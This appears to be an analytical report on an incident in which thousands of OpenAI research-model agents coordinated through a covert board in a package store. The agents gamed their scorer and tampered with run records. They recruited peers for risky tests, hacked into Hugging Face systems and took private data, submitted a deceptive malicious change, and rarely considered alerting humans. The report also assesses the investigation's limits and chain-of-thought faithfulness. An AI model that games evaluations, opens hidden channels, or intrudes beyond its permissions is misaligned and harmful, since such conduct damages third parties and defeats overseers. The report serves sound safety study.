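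About 1,200 agents used the board, which is at most about 6% of those launched if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Most of them were stuck on the same kind of problem, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how often copies of this model would cooperate in ordinary work.

Agents had been leaving notes for one another in OpenAI's package store since May. In mid-June they began coordinating in both directions on a second copy of the store. In a run from 26 June, an agent found a board where agents with different tasks were trying to help one another. The next day, staff investigating a security alert found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

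After the outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the messages, so agents launched on 7 July could not read what earlier agents had written. But OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier boards were in use, so the model may have kept a tendency to look for such channels.

### How the main board grew

By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, some agents had found a way to exchange messages through the new store. At about 23:00, an agent that did not know of this channel posted the first message on what became the main board. It had decided its task was impossible because no other part of the target program used the output of the flaw it had to exploit, and it asked for ideas.

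OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt store to 16:01, about seven hours earlier. The two accounts may be compatible, because Wijk and colleagues found that this agent had left test entries in the store for about seven hours before it thought of using them to communicate.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Only 23 agents joined in the second three hours, and much of the later growth came from new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

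When others began to post, the founding agent concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It apparently did not realize that they were posting because they had found the board it had started.

The messages were short strings, mostly in capital letters, that typically named the sender, made a request and said where to reply. Agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, their similarity helped them communicate as well as act alike.

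A keyword search sorted the messages that agents posted between 7 and 13 July. Excluding files and unclassified entries, 53% shared information or ideas, 27% asked for something and 10% reported results. Only 5% dealt explicitly with coordination, such as claiming a task or telling others to wait, and the rest were automated logs. The 5% figure understates how much the agents coordinated, because an agent that answers a question is also adjusting to another agent.

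### A shared obstacle

The agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, calls this a "universal cheat" and says they had it within four hours. The agents did not trust it, because they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. They called a flag from the cheat "poisoned" once it had appeared in an agent's transcript, and expected it to fail.

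This belief gave agents with different tasks a common goal, because a way past the expected check would help all of them, while a solution to one task helped only the agents that had it. Agents worked on replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the records of their runs and interfering with the scoring. A smaller share of their activity was still on individual tasks, and agents that discovered they had the same task sometimes formed a team.

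### A handover and a coordinator

About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as the founder but a much larger remaining budget. It introduced itself as a duplicate and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, and posted a file containing its findings and unfinished projects. When the newcomer read that the founder had already examined a piece of code, it decided not to examine it again.

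The messages and the reasoning on both sides are strong evidence of influence. This was also a real division of work, because each agent took on its part based on what the other had done or could do. Carlini's compiler agents also left notes for later sessions, but he had told them to, whereas nobody had told the founder to prepare a successor.

The newcomer soon became a leading coordinator. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work. Early on, it kept part of a problem for itself, suggested another part to an agent that had started on the same thing, and gave a third part to another agent. It had sent 31 assignments by about 13:00 on 9 July and went on to send hundreds.

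The coordinator sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July. Over the periods when it was active, it sent around 10%, and other agents sent the rest. This suggests a looser organization than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), in which the coordinator was a "new boss" assigning jobs across the swarm.

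Agents that accepted the coordinator's assignments often passed parts of the work to others, so its influence extended beyond its own messages. The investigators sampled 30 runs at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%. Agents could also put off requests from others. For example, one agent promised to carry out a risky test but later tried to delay it by two hours.

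The coordinator did make a difference to some projects. On 9 July, an agent proposed tests that would send the board information about the scorer after the testing agent's run had ended. Several agents tried this, a few got a little information, and interest faded. The coordinator later revived the project by putting a series of agents in charge of it. The agent it put in charge of studying container resets made little progress. Another agent later built the board's working system for monitoring resets, apparently without being assigned to.

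### Recruiting agents for risky tests

The tests the coordinator revived could interfere with scoring and cause the agent running them to fail its own task. They also did not benefit that agent, since its run would end before the information arrived. The coordinator therefore told the agents in charge to recruit others that had nearly used up their budgets.

Many attempts on 10 July failed. Early on 11 July, recruiters found a promising candidate, and a dozen or more agents offered it suggestions, files or corrections. After the candidate submitted its task, part of the command that started the scorer appeared on the board. Later agents used that fragment to design more precise tests.

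This result depended on cooperation in a way that most of the group's work did not. A lone agent can't learn what happens after it submits, because OpenAI's system then shuts it down. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several other milestones that even a very long-lived single agent could not have reached. That judgement may be true, but nobody has tested it by comparing the group with a single agent given the combined budget of 1,200.

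The agent that had first proposed these tests removed its own test a few minutes before submitting. It estimated that the test had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its task and would probably add little to what was already on the board.

Other experiments were plainly bad for the agents that ran them. In one exchange, an agent urged another to try to make its own container reset, although the attempt might end its run. The second agent agreed, announced the test and promised to report back. Its transcript ends immediately afterwards. Over the next ten minutes, other agents expressed worry, concluded that it was gone for good and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

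Something similar probably happened on the evening of 9 July, when an agent told others to stop an experiment because the volunteers had suddenly fallen silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the preceding five minutes. In the surrounding 16 hours, no more than four stopped in any other five-minute period. The investigators did not confirm that the experiment caused the seven agents to stop running.

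Recruiters chose agents with little budget left, but also at least one with a very large budget. That agent worried about giving up that budget, but it was already poisoned, and other agents persuaded it to agree. The investigators could not determine how its test turned out.

Poisoned agents could have passed by submitting the flag that they believed would disqualify them, because OpenAI had not set up a scorer that checked transcripts. A poisoned agent that wrecked its run for the group therefore gave up a chance to pass that it didn't know it had. It intended a much smaller sacrifice, because it expected to fail anyway.

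### The turn to Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On the morning of 9 July, the founding agent asked the board for help getting access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. Another agent took up the search the next day, and early on 11 July it discovered something about Hugging Face's systems. A second agent reproduced the result and posted its reproduction. A third then left its project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the new work.

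Between 11 and 13 July, agents gained unauthorised access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and took private data and code.

The investigators identified 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% of agents on the board to over 90%, although some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents joined in total. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files were about the attack.

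The timing is strong evidence that the agents influenced one another. They had the same underlying models and the same kinds of tasks for hours or days before most of them turned to Hugging Face. These similarities did not change on the morning of 11 July, so they can't by themselves explain why hundreds of agents switched soon after the discovery appeared on the board.

The switch did not come mainly from the coordinator that had organised the earlier projects, either. It sent some assignments related to the attack but was not one of the main organisers. It asked agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym targets, and seemed to lose interest when they found none. New coordinators emerged during the attack, including the agent that made the main breakthrough that afternoon.

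Agents often specialised in "lanes", their word for parts of the attack. Coordinators assigned some agents to lanes, while other agents looked at what was under way and chose their own. Choosing a lane this way resembles Tomasello's account of the chimpanzee hunt, in which each animal takes the best remaining position. But agents could also read on the board why a lane existed, who was working in it and what those agents still needed.

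### Mailboxes

The agents developed several conventions for using the board, and the investigators could sometimes trace how one spread. In the simplest, agents consistently began their messages with "zz", so other agents listing the store's contents would see those messages first. The founding agent may have got the idea from an existing folder whose name began with those letters. Newcomers then saw the prefix in the messages they read.

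Personal mailboxes took longer to catch on:

1. At 21:13 on 9 July, an agent created a folder where others could leave messages for it, and announced this on the board. It explained that the main list of entries had grown to 14 megabytes. No agent ever posted anything in the folder.
2. About five hours later, an agent called 23619E ran into the same problem and created an inbox. It reasoned that this was not the existing convention but that it might introduce one. A few minutes later it tried to reply to an agent called 23619B in the same way, found that 23619B had no inbox, and used the main list instead.
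3. After another five hours or so, 23619B left a message in 23619E's inbox. By 11 July, 23619B had its own inbox and the two were using both.
4. About eight hours after 23619E had created its inbox, a third inbox appeared. Seven minutes later, another agent inspected it, decided to adopt what it called a new convention, and made its own. That inbox eventually held 124 entries.

The first two mailboxes look like separate inventions prompted by the same problem, an overcrowded list. The second agent did not seem to know of the first one's solution. The last step is the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found in the transcripts, because the agent looked at an inbox, described the convention and then followed it. The agent also gave the overcrowded list as its reason, so it might eventually have thought of a mailbox without this example, but the example explains why it made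 one then and in that form.

By the end of 13 July, agents had posted about 19,500 entries under mailbox folders.

### Holds and vetoes

Agents assigned owners to shared files and tools, and used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO, to avoid interfering with one another's work. These rules worked only if other agents read them and chose to comply. The best example of compliance comes from a small team that had placed a file in shared storage.

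Agent B owned the file, and the team had agreed that only the owner should write to it. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It tested the copy and recalled that agent C had once waited in a similar situation and then acted. D announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded the copy. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off writing and monitor instead.

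On Bratman's account, this episode is informative because a plan had gone wrong and both agents adjusted their parts to keep it going. D also treated an earlier decision as a precedent for the team, which is more than reacting to a missing file. But every member may have wanted the file in place for the sake of its own task, so the episode is good evidence of a joint procedure and weaker evidence that the members intended one another's success.

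One agent found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked on the board for consent to send the email. The agent whose discovery had started the attack on Hugging Face vetoed the idea, and the first agent dropped it.

Explicit trades were rare. In one case, two agents each agreed to watch over the other's file as well as their own, so that the files would survive if either agent crashed.

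### Signed messages

Anyone could post on the board under any name. Around 07:00 on 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action nobody had wanted. About half an hour later, an agent coordinating much of the remaining work announced that future go-aheads would need a digital signature.

To sign messages, an agent creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. It signs with the secret key, and anyone with the published key can check that the signature came from the holder of the secret one. On the board, signatures could show that two messages had the same author, but not that the author had a right to the name it first claimed.

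Within two and a half hours, 19 agents had published keys. By the end of the day they had signed 429 messages, 90 of them from the agent that started the practice. Transcripts show other agents checking that agent's signatures, and one agent created its own keys after seeing its example. At least one other agent considered checking the signature on a message, apparently decided not to, and ran the script that the message authorised.

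Agents began signing messages after a specific failure, and signing addressed its cause, so they did more than settle on whatever habit was common. But many agents had stopped running more than a day before signing began, and well under 1% of all messages were signed.

### Where coordination broke down

Agents could also follow the form of a rule and defeat its purpose. One agent announced a high-stakes plan and said it would proceed unless another agent vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Nobody objected in time, and the agent went ahead. Agents see new messages only when they check the board, so silence over such a short period does not show agreement.

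Another agent told others to leave a repository alone, then found that someone had changed it. The job it had prepared would have run the wrong code, so the agent restored the correct version and posted a veto. Elsewhere, an agent continued to obey a hold after noting that many others were ignoring it.

Early tests of the scorer also caused false alarms. Some agents accidentally triggered their own tests, making others think the scorer had responded, and then had to post corrections and apologies.

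The board could spread bad predictions quickly too. The agents' containers sometimes reset to an earlier state without warning, and many agents tried to work out when the next reset would come. They first attributed the resets to a memory shortage, but dropped that explanation after agents reported resets with little memory in use. Later, one agent inferred a regular schedule from very little evidence and told a team to prepare for the next wave of resets. Other agents soon pointed out that the prediction was wrong.

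Another agent noticed two large waves of resets and expected the next after a similar interval. It persuaded other agents to speed up their plans, but the wave did not come at the predicted time. A monitoring system eventually gave the agents more precise data on resets and seems to have revealed one minor detail of how the resets worked.

These mistakes were small compared with the agents' mistake about the scorer. From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face, the agents on the board spent most of their effort trying to get past the transcript check, which OpenAI had never implemented.

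The agents all got the belief from the ExploitGym paper, but messages on the board helped maintain it. The founding agent told its successor that the scorer was strict, and agents warned newcomers not to look at the shortcut flags. The belief was hard to test because an agent had to submit an answer and would not normally learn whether it had passed. Agents ran the risky tests partly to get that result back to the group. Unlike the groups in the HiddenBench experiments, these agents could not have corrected their mistake by pooling what they knew, because none of them had the missing fact.

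By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way past the check they imagined. They might have got further with more time. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these runs.

Activity on the board fell sharply afterwards. The drop does not show how much the group depended on its coordinators, because many ordinary members disappeared at the same time. The remaining agents kept working until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. One posted a notice telling the others that its access no longer worked.

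## What the investigators' record can support

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct on the board comes from six days of work by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. OpenAI first invited the three to its offices for two days at the end of July. It asked them back twice in August, after they warned that they didn't know how complete their data were and might be missing important events. They could study the agents' logs only at the offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

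Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries and, by the end, about 1,300 transcripts. Most of the entries are pieces of files, which agents had to split up to post. The investigators identified 5,855 files and about 63,000 separate messages. They decoded 4,489 of the files but inspected far fewer, leaving much of what the agents shared with one another unread.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in the time available. If they averaged only a million tokens each, the set would contain about a billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than seven years. The investigators therefore had AI agents, called analysis agents here, do most of the reading and search, summarise and classify the transcripts. These agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

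### Messages that made no sense alone

The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared in many messages, was a stage in one of the group's projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of the coordinator that had taken over the founding agent's research. The mistake could easily make the group seem more organised than it was, because a request that may have come from a single agent would look like part of a plan the group had already adopted.

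The investigators were also unsure whether a name on the board always belonged to the same agent. To settle such questions, they traced messages to the points in the transcripts where agents had written and read them. The writer's transcript shows what the agent was trying to do when it posted, and a reader's transcript shows what that agent did next. Tracing helped the investigators understand the messages and gave them their best evidence that one agent had influenced another.

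After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. According to The Indian Express, Cotra said they learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on their last day on site.

To establish the order of events, the investigators had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for instance in the output of a command, and estimated the times in between. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and tried to recover each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time, and 99.8% were within five minutes.

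The check somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and it mostly tested stretches with a known time close by. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. One agent's action appeared to predate the board, which the investigators attributed to a wrong time, a misordered transcript or a classifier error. The shift of hundreds of agents towards Hugging Face took hours, so that finding doesn't depend on precise timing, but a claim that one agent acted minutes after another might if no known time lies near either action.

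### From under a third of the activity to nearly all of it

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen were about Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some messages that the search had missed, the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

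A gap that large harms a study of coordination more than it harms a study of single agents. If 30% of messages came from agents in the set, and those agents were chosen at random, both sides of a two-agent exchange would be available only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and all sides of a three-agent exchange less than 3% of the time. An investigator could still learn how individual agents reasoned, but would rarely see an exchange from every agent's side.

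On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They drew another 100 messages, and an analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more it found a likely or clear author but not the action, in some cases because the transcript broke off too early or because a container reset had erased part of it. (The detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so one of its counts must be wrong.)

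Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. If the true share were 95%, a sample of 100 would still turn up 99 or more known authors about 4% of the time, so "well over" is reasonable but not certain. Because many transcripts have gaps, the set contains a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board, so both sides of a two-agent exchange should be available more than 80% of the time.

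The agents also used other channels. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through its package store. The investigators found this estimate consistent with what they saw but did not check it carefully. Some agents exchanged files through outside services. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered entries in small tests that were easy to spot, and the investigators could not rule out subtler changes.

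### No agents from outside the board

OpenAI selected the 1,196 transcripts by searching ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for the board's name. This was a sensible way to find out which agents had written and read the messages. But every agent in the set had at least come across the board, so the investigators had no comparison group.

Many other agents presumably had unsolvable tasks and large budgets but never found the board. They may have given up, submitted a wrong answer or looked for other ways to cheat. Without their transcripts, no one can tell how much of the behaviour on the board resulted from access to it and how much any agent in the same position would have shown alone.

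The selection also limits the figure of over 90% joining the attack to agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, so the figure does not apply to copies of the model in general. The search would include an agent that opened the board and then declined to take part, but it leaves out the agents that turned away earliest, such as one that noticed traces of other agents' downloads and went back to its task without ever reaching the board.

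A partial substitute is to compare the same agent before and after it found the board, since most transcripts cover both periods. But agents had often spent hours failing at their tasks before they found the board, and that could also have changed their behaviour.

The set allows a rough comparison of the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts, or about 10%, but Wijk and colleagues put its share of the agents in the attack at about 5%. Sol agents on the board may have been less likely to join the attack, or they may have had smaller budgets or started at other times. OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched on each model, so outsiders cannot work out how often either model's agents found the board.

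### What the classifiers counted

Many of the investigators' figures come from twelve sweeps of the whole transcript set. In each, GPT-5.6 Sol went through the transcripts piece by piece, listed passages that showed a particular behaviour and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions.

One sweep looked for agents that had considered alerting humans to what was going on. It returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. The conclusion that this was very rare still holds, because even if six cases were real and the sweep had found only one in five, 30 agents would have considered alerting someone, only about 2% of the set. None of the agents in the confirmed cases alerted anyone.

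Estimates of how many agents wanted to alter their transcripts depend mainly on the definition used. In the final sweep, at least 20% of agents showed clear interest. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer. Both figures might be accurate for what they measure, but quoting either without its criterion could mislead readers by a factor of more than two.

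Counting messages with simple text patterns introduced another kind of error. The investigators counted 351 messages as sent back to the board by the risky tests when the scorer ran, but they expect most of these to be false positives, because an agent that set off its own test by accident produced the same sort of message. Their count of 24,778 messages addressed to a particular agent is probably much too low, because the pattern matched only a few of the many ways agents addressed one another.

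The figure of about 700 agents in the attack also comes from a sweep. It counted both agents that took part directly and those that did something clearly useful for the attack, such as looking for login details. Wijk and colleagues do not give an error rate for it. The finding that most agents on the board became involved would hold even with a fairly large error, but the agents counted did very different amounts of work.

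Some checks used far fewer transcripts. The investigators ran classifiers over only 10 to 30 to find out whether agents understood that their behaviour was unintended, and saw no case in which an agent decided the attack was an intended part of its task. Finding no such case in 30 randomly chosen transcripts is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 10%. With 10 transcripts, the limit is about 26%.

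Two of the twelve sweeps dealt directly with coordination. One looked for large joint projects and the other for team structures, but the investigators did not have time to read and use many of the results. Their account of how the agents worked together therefore relies largely on traced episodes and on counts of particular kinds of message. These establish, sometimes in great detail, that the coordination happened, but not how typical each form was.

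### Analysts that resembled the agents

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice the omission for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a post by Greenblatt that describes such outputs as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

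The analysts also tended to take the side of the agent they were reading about. This could bias the record, whereas random mistakes would mostly add noise. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous".

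This bias affects the evidence on cooperation. Agents on the board often wrote as if they belonged to an organisation with teams, owners and deadlines, and a credulous analyst will repeat that description as fact. Wijk and colleagues worry that the summaries exaggerate how coordinated and impressive the agents were.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident. An analyst and an agent that run on the same model may find the same arguments reasonable, and two copies of the analyst may make the same mistake, as copies of Claude Opus 5.5 did in Beaumaster and Schrater's Hanabi experiment. So the second analyst's opinion of the malicious change was a weaker check than a person's opinion would have been, and perhaps weaker than the opinion of another developer's model.

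The investigators also could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately deceived them. Sol agents had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have prompted the analysts to protect the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught any.

Some of the evidence depends very little on an analyst's judgement. Anyone with a copy of the board can use the published keys to check the 429 signed messages, and recorded end times show the cluster of seven runs that stopped within five minutes. Accounts of what an agent decided are less reliable. After trying to delay its promised test by two hours, one agent wrote that it would honour the promise, but the analyst's account doesn't make clear whether it ran the test, which is the most important fact for any claim that it made a sacrifice.

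The investigators believe a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They also say they could not have studied the incident in six days without AI help.

### What OpenAI withheld

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed them to publish only thirty, so they paraphrased others.

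The paraphrases lose details that matter for questions about shared intention. They mostly use "I", so a reader can't tell from them when an agent wrote as a member of a group. Even "we" in the verbatim passages is weak evidence of that, because agents often use it when they mean only themselves, as in "We just poisoned ourselves".

OpenAI also withheld details of the agents' budgets, some other quantities and part of the account of how it trained and used the research model. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in their report. Readers cannot check this themselves, but Wijk and colleagues saw the unredacted material and had the right to describe the terms of their access.

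### Scope and independence

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. OpenAI added one of them, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out the boards that agents had used since May and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

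METR had published a more demanding standard in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside investigators should be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data. It would also help to remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

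The six days fit that description of a first investigation. The investigators had transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to its own researchers as well. They therefore could not do the most useful experiment, which was to start copies of the model on the same tasks without a board and see what they did.

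Critics objected to the terms for several reasons. The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, as saying that the investigation covered only a small part of events, and arguably not the most important one. He considers the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure more important for judging how severe the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the intellectual property argument, pointing out that outside experts get access to nuclear systems and aircraft, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

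OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They took no payment apart from the free computing. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of their editing decisions. But they stand by their substantive claims. They call the arrangement an "excellent precedent" because OpenAI shared so much raw material and supplied more when they asked. OpenAI also called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use what it had learned to support future investigations better.

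Pressure of this kind is more likely to have led the investigators to soften the report's wording or leave things out than to have produced its evidence of coordination, because that evidence reflects poorly on OpenAI. The restricted scope is a bigger problem because it prevented the investigators from finding out whether July was typical, even if they could write about that month frankly.

These terms were at least looser than some earlier ones. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, under a nondisclosure agreement that required METR to submit its text for OpenAI's approval. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors for longer work inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam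 Altman, to give assessors the same access as an employee. Under one agreement, six people from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and the Apollo staff may explain how any redaction affects their conclusions.

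## Stated reasons as evidence of motive

The transcripts include the agents' chains of thought, in which many of them gave reasons for joining the attack on Hugging Face, for risking their own tasks or, occasionally, for holding back. Other agents could not read this text, so it is better evidence of motive than the messages on the board, which agents posted to get something from each other. An appeal to the common good in a message could simply be persuasion. Even in its chain of thought, though, a model can write down a reason that had little to do with what it did.

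### Reasons for joining the attack

Wijk and colleagues had an analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July, the busiest hour for joining. The analysis agent tagged every motive it detected, so one agent could receive several tags.

| Reason detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
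| Task solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the agent's target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, or nearly four tags per agent, and at least 86 agents had both of the most common tags (97 + 89 − 100). The analysis agent also picked a primary motive for each agent. It chose learning about the scorer or getting access to its code for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues think these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another run's records for reasons other than copying a solution.

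They did not have time to inspect the tags closely, and classifier errors matter most for the small counts. Ten mistaken tags would hardly change the first row but would account for almost half of the last.

The table does not show that about a fifth of the agents were altruistic and the rest selfish. Information about the scorer would have helped every stuck agent on the board, so an agent that wanted it for itself would get the same tag as one that wanted it for the group. The last row also includes reciprocity, where an agent may help because it expects something in return. The tags cover only the decision to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that at other times agents usually shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks. The investigators did not notice any free-riding, such as an agent working only on its own task while urging others to do the generally useful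 work.

Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. The agent that made the main breakthrough on the afternoon of 11 July noted that another agent had already searched one promising dataset and found nothing. It thought other agents' logs might still contain something new, and that it could use its large budget to "help broader ecosystem". In that one passage, it hoped to make progress on its own task, explored without a definite plan and offered to help others.

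### Agents that put their own tasks at risk

A stated wish to help is more convincing when the agent gives something up to act on it. Some of the group's experiments would almost certainly leave the volunteer unable to complete its own task. In one case, another agent authorised such a test on condition that the volunteer accept "permadeath", a video-game term for a death that the player can't undo. The volunteer believed it was poisoned, meaning it had already seen the shortcut flag and expected the scorer to reject it. It reasoned that it couldn't fix its own situation and that the team was asking for the test, then decided to go ahead.

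The agent that others recruited despite its very large budget reasoned similarly before it agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The agent that tried to put off its promised test by two hours had originally given the reason "We should obey collective" for agreeing to it. Another agent then pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the reluctant agent was poisoned and had no score to lose, while the information would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget. It weighed this against "continuity and fairness", the value of the information to many others and its own reduced prospects, and decided to honour the commitment.

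What an agent gives up by running a test is its chance of passing without the test minus its chance of passing with it. Suppose the test is certain to ruin the agent's task. An agent that expects to pass 40% of the time gives up 40 percentage points, while a poisoned agent that puts its chances at 2% gives up only 2, even if the test ends its run immediately. All three volunteers thought their prospects were already poor. They used the language of sacrifice, but by their own estimates they were giving up little. (The large budget could still have been useful to the group, so ending that run early might have cost the other agents more than it cost the volunteer.)

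The third agent's reasoning also repeats the argument it had just received. This is consistent with the agent finding the argument convincing, but also with it giving in to pressure and using the argument as a justification.

Recruiters looked mainly for agents with little left to lose, so the volunteers' behavior does not show what an agent with good prospects would have done. A more useful case is the agent that first proposed the scorer tests and then removed its own test because of the risk to its task. This is only one agent, but its concern for the group clearly had a limit.

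A less dramatic case may be better evidence of willingness to help. An agent considering a scorer test recognised that its run would probably end before the test returned any information. It concluded, "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." The agent was still considering how it might pass, and a malfunctioning test could have ruined its chance. But the published passage does not mention this risk, so the agent may not have thought it was giving anything up.

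### Agents that held back

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that inferred that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face. It decided not to take part at all, to avoid what it called malicious activity. A second agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines, but it held off because of the ethical risks. As far as the investigators know, it never used the key for that, but it kept investigating and using stolen login details.

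The vetoed email is the best-documented case of restraint because the record includes both agents' reasoning. One agent wanted to email a dataset's owner but wondered, before asking the board for consent, whether this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The other agent vetoed the email for much the same reason, and the first dropped the plan. Both agents stated the objection before they acted on it, and their actions fit what they had written.

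Yet Wijk and colleagues note that both agents were generally hacking, and they think the one that issued the veto probably took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who read only its reasoning about the email would expect a more cautious agent.

More often, agents recognised a problem and carried on. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the few agents that considered alerting humans, one decided that reporting exposed login details was not its task, and another noted that it had no user to notify. Neither looked for another way to report what it had seen. Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns only rarely changed what agents did, so such a concern in a transcript is a poor predictor of restraint.

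### Whether the stated reason drove the action

A stated reason can mislead an observer about motive. Something else may have driven the action, the reason may be real but incomplete, or the words may not mean what they would if a person had written them.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. One way to test this is to alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study of Claude models in which experimenters cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake, that step probably had little effect. Fish and colleagues used the same idea when they inserted sentences into pricing agents' plans.

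A more common test adds a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses this version:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The experimenters ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor favours another option, which they pick at random.
3. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the professor's option, and then assess whether its reasoning is faithful.

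In the simplest form of the test, reasoning counts as faithful if it mentions the hint. Suppose a model switches its answer on 30 questions when given a hint, and mentions the hint on 12 of them. It scores 40%, and in the other 18 cases it apparently left out an influence on its answer.

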